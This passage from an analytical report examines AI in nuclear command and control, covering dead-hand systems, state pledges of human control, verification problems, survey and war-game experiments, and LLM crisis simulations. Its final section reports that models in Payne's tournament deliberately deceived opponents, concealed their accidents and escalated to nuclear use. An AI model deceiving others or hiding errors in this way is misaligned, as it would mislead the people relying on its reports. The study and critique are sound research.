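American presidents prepared for the possible loss of leadership by delegating to people. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others authority to launch in various circumstances. Like Perimeter's fourth step, this transferred launch authority, but without a machine. It also meant more people could start a nuclear war while the president was still alive, whereas Perimeter was supposed to transfer authority only after explosions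 and a loss of contact.

Britain relies on letters of last resort, in which each prime minister tells the commanders of the country's missile submarines whether to retaliate. Britain makes the letters' existence public but keeps their contents secret, so an attacker can't count on preventing a response by killing the prime minister. The letters provide much of the deterrent effect of a dead hand without automating retaliation, but only because the submarines are likely to survive an attack. A state whose weapons are all in known silos doesn't have hours to check whether its government has survived before deciding to launch.

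### What AI does in nuclear command now

American officials describe AI in nuclear forces in more detail than Russian or Chinese officials do. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes two heads of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. In October 2024 one said that advanced AI and data analysis "improve our deterrence posture", and saw potential for combining conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse vast streams of data.

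In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack.

Both descriptions can be right, because Strategic Command has a large staff that reads intelligence, maintains networks and writes plans, and AI could be integral to that work without helping to assess an attack. Correll was also reporting on a department-wide drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to emphasize how much his command was using AI. Neither commander describes software that judges whether an attack is real or recommends a nuclear response. Kimball warns that a president could one day receive a menu of retaliatory options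 devised by algorithms, but does not present this as current practice.

AI may reach nuclear command without anyone having decided to put it there. Kimball reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. Scharre and Depp say that the American military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. If the same networks come to serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an AI program that officers adopted for conventional war could shape what they believe in a nuclear crisis. This is an inference, but it assumes only that existing plans go ahead.

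There is very little evidence about what Russia and China have automated. Russia has published principles about military AI without describing its nuclear systems. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao's comment was about the armed forces in general, not nuclear forces specifically. China's move toward launch on warning gives it a motive to develop faster warning software, but doesn't show that it has deployed any.

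An American planner would have to guess whether Russia or China was ahead in nuclear automation. Russian and Chinese planners would also have to guess about the United States, though to a lesser degree. Outsiders learned about Perimeter only years after the Soviet Union built it.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control. The table uses statements that the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collected in July 2026. The last column shows whether each state has also accepted human control over the work that informs a decision, such as warning and analysis.

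| State | What it has said | Covers what informs the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times (2022) | Yes, in a joint paper with the United States and France |
| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022) | Yes |
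| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Not stated |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" (2026) | Unclear |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (2026) | Not stated |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | Yes, in a 2024 summit document |
| Israel, North Korea | No pledge | No |

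The KGB's VRYAN program assessed the American threat but never had authority to launch anything, so a promise covering only launch decisions would have permitted it. Yet according to *Out of the Loop*, its biased assessments contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

Even the broader wording is loose. It commits a state to human "involvement" in warning and analysis, which an officer could provide by approving a computer's summary. The US Congress used narrower wording in its defence act for 2025, which said that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. That passage does not mention how the president reaches those decisions.

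The best-known promise dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary made the same point. It was the first such statement between the two countries, and it came when their nuclear talks had stalled. It did not specify what either country would do next, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, written after July 2026, still found it unclear whether they had taken any steps in line with it.

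### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report to relevant forums on how they carry them out.

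The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine nuclear states voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan did not. Three of those six had made a promise in 2022 similar to the resolution's main demand, and the resolution took note of the French and British promise.

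Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general. It may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution, which also goes beyond what the states had offered. That resolution covers whole command systems, including communications, and invites governments to report on them to others. A state could intend to keep people in charge of launch and still refuse to let the Assembly supervise how. The vote therefore suggests that the six prefer promises that nobody else can interpret or check, but it is poor evidence that they plan to automate.

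The United States had already retreated a little in its diplomacy. Kimball notes that the first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version left it out.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

The United States and China returned to the subject twice in autumn 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at a September summit in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

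Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's remark is a general proposal and doesn't confirm Bessent's account.

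The public evidence for the agreement is one American official's account of a private conversation. He had little reason to invent it, and Xinhua's wording fits his account. But because the agreement is unwritten, neither side can hold the other to specific terms. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how it would work or who would monitor it, and must still decide which operations count as major. A nuclear launch surely would, but raising a missile force's alert level might not.

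The Shenzhen agreement is broader than the Lima statement in one way, since it covers conventional operations that could lead to nuclear war. But in Lima the two leaders named nuclear weapons, and both governments published the result.

### Whether Russia has made a pledge

In a paper published in January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had not made this kind of pledge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) counts Russia among the seven states that have promised human control "in some form".

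The difference is mostly one of timing, since Schwartz and Horowitz were right in January and Jensen and colleagues were right in August. In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint", but it was referring to weapons in general. In the same document it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. Russia's statement about nuclear weapons came in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter post that quoted the passage by mid-April, welcomed it as apparently the first Russian statement of its kind.

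It is less clear whether the passage is a pledge, because it describes Russia's current practice without quite promising to keep it. It says that Russia "ensures" decisive human involvement on an ongoing basis, with strict control by the country's highest leaders, and calls this approach a constant.

Perimeter also fits the Russian wording about a decisive human role, because officers in a bunker choose whether to fire the command missiles. It is harder to reconcile with strict control by the highest leadership, since the system gives those officers authority when that leadership seems to be dead. Russia could reply that its leaders exercise control by deciding whether to switch the system on.

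### Whether promises about software can matter

States are using the pledges to try to solve the assurance game of automation, but a rival may not believe a promise that requires no sacrifice to make.

Suppose, for illustration, that state A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that state B will secretly automate. Suppose also that 95 percent of governments that intend to hold back would publicly pledge not to automate, as would 80 percent of those that intend to automate, since nobody can catch them. If B makes the pledge, A's estimate falls only to 27 percent. If B refuses, it rises to 63 percent. Once most states have signed, A therefore learns more from a state's silence than from its signature. But silence can have other causes. Israel, for example, doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on how it controls them.

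Now suppose that breaking the pledge would do a government enough harm that only 20 percent of those planning to automate would make the pledge. A's estimate then falls to 8 percent after a pledge. A promise is reassuring only if governments that intend to break it would be reluctant to make it.

Software makes verification difficult because a state could install an automatic mode soon after an inspection. Schwartz and Horowitz consider it highly unlikely that any state would share the source code of such a system. Even a state that did would have to prove that the shared code was the code it actually used. If automated threats bring an advantage, a state may also pretend to have a launch system that it doesn't have, so inspectors would have to detect false claims as well as false denials.

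Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding agreement against automated launch, though they admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. They argue that a formal commitment would give states more to lose by violating it, especially if each signatory also wrote it into domestic law. States could announce in advance that they would impose sanctions on anyone their intelligence services caught building such a system. A secret programme needs engineers and officers, and some of them might object to breaking the law or reveal the programme.

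This reasoning is more convincing for the United States or Britain, where legislators can ask questions, than for North Korea. According to the same article, a pledge would be weakest when a state is losing a conventional war, because the state may gamble on automated nuclear threats and sanctions would then be a minor worry.

The promises may also require little sacrifice, because governments never wanted to do what they are giving up. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine, partly because real data on nuclear war are so scarce and adversaries could deceive the system. It describes arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as more dangerous, since they may push people toward war even while people keep formal control. Perimeter's history partly supports this view, since the Soviet military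 apparently drew back from the fully automatic version without any treaty. If this view is right, the most widely shared promise addresses the least likely danger, and negotiators should focus on warning and decision support.

### Checks that governments could adopt

Kimball proposes that states keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and build automatic "tripwires" into command systems to block any step toward nuclear use that a human hasn't approved. He would also bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war had started.

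Physical separation is easier to verify than a promise about code, because visitors could in principle see that two systems share no cable and that an officer has to turn a key. But it isn't a complete safeguard. *Out of the Loop* cites Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, as proof that attackers can reach computers with no internet connection. People can also pass errors along, as in June 1980, when the false missile counts reached bomber crews through officers who were following their checklists.

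A ban on AI in targeting would be harder to check, because planners could use the software privately and type in the results. Other states could only ask questions. Kimball suggests that nuclear states regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools their command systems use and what safeguards they have. Such reports could be false or uninformative, but governments would at least have to decide what they mean by human control before writing them. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states are not actively discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

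The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 needs no inspectors. If a Chinese program raised an alert by mistake, China could say so, and the United States could check the explanation against its satellite data. But the channel works only if both sides answer. China reportedly gave the United States little notice before testing a submarine-launched missile in July 2026, although the two had discussed regular notification of such tests.

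Governments could also reduce the reasons for automating. Kimball wants them to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, since a leader with hours to decide gains little from a machine's speed. He also proposes freezing the number of strategic launchers, which satellites can count: fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China, including empty silos, and about 96 for France and Britain together. Schwartz and Horowitz would instead modernise nuclear forces to strengthen the second strike, so that fewer states fear losing their leaders and weapons in a single attack.

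These remedies can conflict. Modernising forces may alarm a rival, while a freeze could preserve the weakness of a state that already doubts its ability to retaliate. Backup communications, better-protected command posts and quieter submarines avoid much of this problem because they help a state retaliate without adding launchers that threaten a rival.

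## Experiments with people

No state has turned on an automated launch system during a crisis and told its rival it had done so. To study whether such a threat would work and how officers would treat a machine's advice, researchers put people in hypothetical crises and record their choices.

### Putin's threat and the machine's

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument on British adults and members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

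In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support Britain crossing it. The table shows how answers about the AI differed from answers about Putin, in percentage points where the study gives a figure.

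| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use after a crossing | 12.3 points higher | Higher | Same, about 39% |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
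| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of those who read about the machine strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about Putin. An explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin may have contributed to this difference. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the second survey because a real system might have an override. People still found the machine's threat more credible than Putin's, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

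Schwartz and Horowitz later summarised the experiment as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first survey found both effects. The second found only the effect on credibility, and the MPs showed only the effect on backing down.

### How the answers compare with the theory

In the earlier red-line example, a state should yield once it thinks the chance of a launch is above about 2 percent. The MPs put that chance at 39 percent even when Putin kept control of the launch decision. This supports Pauly and McDermott's view that a human leader can pose a believable risk without a machine.

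Yet 42 to 47 percent of the public in the first survey supported crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that these people felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia, or thought that Russia was bluffing. The size of the threat may matter too. If the gain from crossing equals the loss from yielding, someone who puts the chance of a launch at 39 percent should still cross if a launch would be less than about four times as bad as yielding. A war that destroys the country would be far worse than that, but the launch of "at least one" weapon might not be.

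The fear of accidents is harder to reconcile with the theory. Whether a state yields should depend roughly on how much more dangerous it is to cross the line than to respect it. In the first survey, the machine raised the perceived chance of a launch after a crossing by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived chance of a launch without a crossing by slightly more, so a respondent who calculated carefully would have had no extra reason to back down. Some backed down anyway, perhaps because the situation felt more dangerous overall. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents may itself make a target give in, although it could equally lead the target to attack or sabotage the machine.

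### Why the MPs backed down

The MPs thought a launch equally likely in both versions but were less willing to cross the line when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have preferred the safer choice because they were less sure of their estimate for the machine, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to excuse to voters if a machine was in charge.

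The first explanation works only if the MPs were uncertain and also disliked unknown odds more than known ones, as many people do. Without that dislike, uncertainty would make no difference, because a 39 percent chance of a launch produces the same average loss whether a person is confident in that figure or guessing. The voter explanation doesn't need this assumption, but it implies that the machine changed the political consequences of backing down more than it changed the fear of war.

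The MPs may also have expected a machine's attack to be worse, because a machine might keep firing when Putin could stop after one weapon. The survey asked how likely Russia was to use at least one weapon, so an MP who expected ten from the machine and one from Putin could have given the same answer for both. A survey could test this by asking how many weapons Russia would fire.

The design could also have affected the answers. Each MP read both versions, in random order, and could see what the researchers were comparing. An MP who had just written "40 percent" might have repeated it to seem consistent, which would hide a real difference in credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds such designs generally valid, and they needed one because their sample was so small.

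The nine-point drop could also be due to chance. It is about ten of the 117 MPs. If the machine made no difference, a drop this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, but the researchers tested three outcomes, so the chance that at least one would look this strong is up to 6 percent. The experiment is worth repeating with another parliament before anyone bases policy on it.

### What the scenario takes for granted

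In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the launch system is on. This removes what may be the biggest obstacle to such a threat, the difficulty of proving that it is real.

If a government thought there was only an even chance that the machine was on, and the machine's effect on credibility shrank in proportion, the 12.3 points would become about six. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a doubtful claim could add some credibility, and that a state could strengthen the claim through a demonstration, a public announcement or a private message. They leave the question of how far doubt weakens the threat to later research.

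Automating the threat seemed to do Russia little extra political harm. An earlier version of the study by Schwartz and Horowitz also reports how people responded to a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear use. The automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour more military spending and support nuclear disarmament less than the vaguer threat did. But on these measures it was no worse for Russia than Putin's own explicit threat. The backlash may therefore come mainly from threatening nuclear war openly. Fear of Russia was also so high in both cases that it had little room to rise.

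### War games with a vulnerable command system

Survey researchers tell people what the threat is and ask for a reaction, whereas players in a war game argue with colleagues and write their own plan, which may include automation that nobody suggested to them.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran such a game with 580 players in 115 teams, at institutions including the US Naval War College and Stanford University and in countries including Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half the players were senior professionals, and 16 percent had technical or policy expertise in nuclear weapons. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong rival had claimed a border region and stirred up an uprising there. In the second, the rival had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

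The researchers varied whether a team could hack the rival's nuclear command system and whether the rival could hack the team's. Either attack had a high chance of success and would stop all nuclear launches for an unknown length of time.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. Every team that used them could hack its rival. Nuclear weapons were used by 21 percent of the teams that could hack their rival and were safe from hacking themselves, and by 11 percent of those that could hack their rival but were also vulnerable. If the groups were about the same size, the finding is based on nine or ten teams.

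This fits the part of the earlier first-strike argument that says a state needs less suspicion to strike if it can weaken retaliation. The argument also implies that fear of being disarmed should push a team to strike, but that did not happen. Of the players whose teams were vulnerable and could not hack back, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the weakness led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their own weapons would still work.

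The vulnerable teams instead looked for ways to ensure they could retaliate, and some gave up human control to do it. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system, and planned to tell its rival. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

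These plans support the argument by Horowitz and colleagues that states unsure of their second strike have the most reason to automate. They seem to count against Reiter's claim that leaders avoid binding themselves in this way. But the players were in a three-hour game and did not have to live with the arrangement afterwards, as a prime minister who tied a nuclear launch to losing a war would. Schneider and colleagues also illustrate the pattern with quotations but do not say how many teams chose automation.

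Teams trusted their own cyberattack much more than the evidence justified. The briefing described it in almost the same uncertain terms as the rival's cyberattack. Yet in the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams that had a cyberattack and were not vulnerable to one used it, as did 92 percent of the teams that had one and were also vulnerable. Just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyberattack included one in their plans anyway. Many players considered a cyberattack on nuclear command less likely to escalate the crisis because it was hidden and hard to trace.

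One team promised nuclear retaliation for a successful attack on its command system, while most teams that could make such an attack did so and thought it fairly safe. The teams never played against each other, so the researchers could not see how these choices would interact, but they might have led to a nuclear war that neither side had planned.

### Games about autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an exploratory RAND war game about conventional forces. Players raised or lowered their systems' autonomy to signal resolve, much as Lowther and McGiffin want a president to do with a nuclear system. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

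The RAND study also concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. If so, a state that makes its systems more autonomous in order to look determined may also make them less able to notice when its rival backs down. A single game about conventional war is weak evidence about nuclear forces, but unlike most games with human players, this one let machine speed affect events.

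The later rounds of the CSIS games tested how people respond when they can't tell how far a rival has automated. The rival's moves followed a script that grew more violent whatever the players did. After widespread conventional strikes on military bases, satellites and early-warning radars, players who did not know the extent of the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response than players who did, but they did not think nuclear escalation was significantly more likely than the informed players did.

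The players' discussions suggest why this could still be dangerous. Some feared that attacking a rival's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and worsen their advice. CSIS warns that a state could blind its rival and set off a dead hand. However, the stronger response was the only statistically significant difference among several comparisons, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

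### Measuring automation bias

If people keep the final decision, safety depends on whether they notice when the machine is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these ten rounds, after participants answered, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change theirs.

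Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they come to see its limits as they learn more.

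But changing an answer is an error only if the recommendation is wrong, so these rates measure reliance on the machine and don't show directly how often it misled people. The researchers also couldn't assign people's backgrounds at random, and those who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as being more confident in general.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time and the civilians 11.6 percent. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but the cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often on either count.)

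Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians', and that military education may be one reason. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets may have ignored the adviser more often because they were good at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who do well in practice change their answers less. Another difference is that the civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots became common.

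A comparison among the cadets is more convincing. They followed an adviser described as extensively tested and trained 8.5 percent of the time, and one described as still in testing 4.6 percent of the time. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The same descriptions had almost no effect on the civilians. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the cadets' skill can't explain why they paid attention to the descriptions.

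### From aircraft to missile warnings

The cadets learned after each practice round whether they had been right. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have never practised on real ones, so they may have less reason than the cadets to trust their own judgement over the software. A long record of accurate warnings could also make officers less likely to doubt the software when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

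Extra officers, like extra sensors, help only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three officers has a 25 percent chance of accepting a false warning. If they judge independently, all three will accept it about 1.6 percent of the time. If all three trust the same program for the same reason, the chance that all three accept it could be close to 25 percent.

People can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Officers therefore need to learn when their software is likely to fail, rather than to distrust it in general.

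### What players can tell us about leaders

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which political elites generally responded to changes in a scenario the same way the public did. This is some reason to take surveys of ordinary people seriously, although other studies have found large gaps between the two groups' basic support for using nuclear weapons. Public opinion also matters directly. In experiments, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

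Differences between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy than the raw numbers. If people who read about a machine fear a launch more than people who read about Putin, the machine is probably the reason. The MPs' 39 percent estimate is much less reliable as a forecast. Still, officials sometimes estimate risks that large. American intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

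A survey also records only first reactions, which can change. A survey of Kennedy's advisers on the first day of the Cuban crisis would have missed their later turn to a blockade. Games capture some of this change. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. But three hours among strangers is very different from a week with little sleep among people whose careers and families are at stake. We don't know which way this biases the results. Players may take more risks because nobody will die, or fewer because they don't want researchers to see them start a simulated nuclear war.

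Most war games are also too small to separate a real effect from the habits of the particular players. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, small runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in war gaming but would be unacceptable in other sciences. Schneider and colleagues largely avoided this problem by running 115 teams through the same scenarios, but to do that they had to leave out a live opponent. Their game is therefore better evidence of what a cabinet would plan than of what would happen if two cabinets acted on their plans against each other.

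Games can affect policy even when they prove little. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the belief that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun.

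## Simulations with AI models

Schneider and colleagues needed 580 people to play two short scenarios, and no team faced a live opponent. Language models can play a whole crisis against each other, as many times as a researcher's budget allows, and write down a reason for every move. The results are direct evidence of how such models might advise officials, but weaker evidence of how leaders would behave.

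The first two studies date from 2024. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a simulated conflict and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and nuclear attacks were rare. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with details of the scenario.

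### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set up a longer game in which players could remember and deceive. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

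On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved simultaneously, so each had to guess the other's move.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats against cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but a rule that simulated accidents turned it into an all-out attack. In the second scenario of Schneider and colleagues, 9 percent of the human teams used nuclear weapons, though the rules were very different.

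Threats seldom made a model back down. The ladder included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions. After an explicit conditional threat, the other side chose a less aggressive action on the next turn 27 percent of the time. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the rate was 18 percent by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another.

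Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But one state in every game had instructions to press for advantage, so the crisis had begun before anyone could make a threat. A threat at that stage often has to make a rival give something up, which is harder than deterring it. The 27 percent figure also needs to be compared with how often models moved down the escalation ladder when nobody had threatened them.

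Payne also argues that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game reached the nuclear rungs of the ladder on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But that is only one game, and when GPT-5.2 played itself with equally high credibility, the game lasted all 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. When Gemini played itself, credibility was low and the game reached the nuclear rungs on the first turn.

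A better-supported finding is that a reputation for honesty does not help a state deter rivals if it honestly announces restraint. Opponents often rated GPT-5.2 as highly reliable, but in games without a deadline it consistently held back, so they kept advancing. Schelling and Powell were concerned specifically with whether a rival believes a threat.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

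| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

With so few games, chance could partly explain the shift in win rates. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is harder to attribute to chance. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

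GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to notice the change in its behavior. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios than the games without them. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

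A deadline also differs from the time pressure that worries Lowther and McGiffin. The models could take as long as they needed over each decision, but they knew they would eventually run out of chances to act. Their situation was therefore closer to that of a state acting before a rival's lead becomes permanent than to that of a president with six minutes to respond.

### How the other side read accidents

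Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going wrong, and the game then replaced it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none ever told them. Some planned to take advantage of the impression the accident had made. The opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

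Assuming intent was often reasonable, though. Claude went beyond what it had signalled in 70 percent of its actions in the middle of the ladder, which included nuclear threats and limited nuclear use. Even at the game's highest accident rate, only about one in five of those cases would have been an accident. Because Claude also deceived its opponents deliberately, they could not recognise its real accidents.

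The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 depends on governments sending the kind of message that no model sent.

### Whether the scoring produced the escalation

Payne's rules rewarded aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat against cities counted at full value only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models had no access to the numbers behind the escalation ladder, but they could learn from which side gained territory each turn.

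The rules also left out much of what makes nuclear war unattractive. A large enough gain ended the game at once, so a state could win with a nuclear attack before its victim had a turn to retaliate. On the last turn before a deadline, a small nuclear attack also had no later consequences. The result counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn. Because the game had no secure second strike, it is a poor test of mutual assured destruction.

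Every game also had to have a winner. The settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which each side gave something up, would have counted as a defeat for whichever side held slightly less territory. Under these rules, conceding could only hurt a model's position, which may be why no model did.

The accident rule made the games more violent because it only escalated actions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals mix these forced escalations with the models' own choices. It also notes that the two accidental all-out wars ended their games immediately, so neither side could explain or respond.

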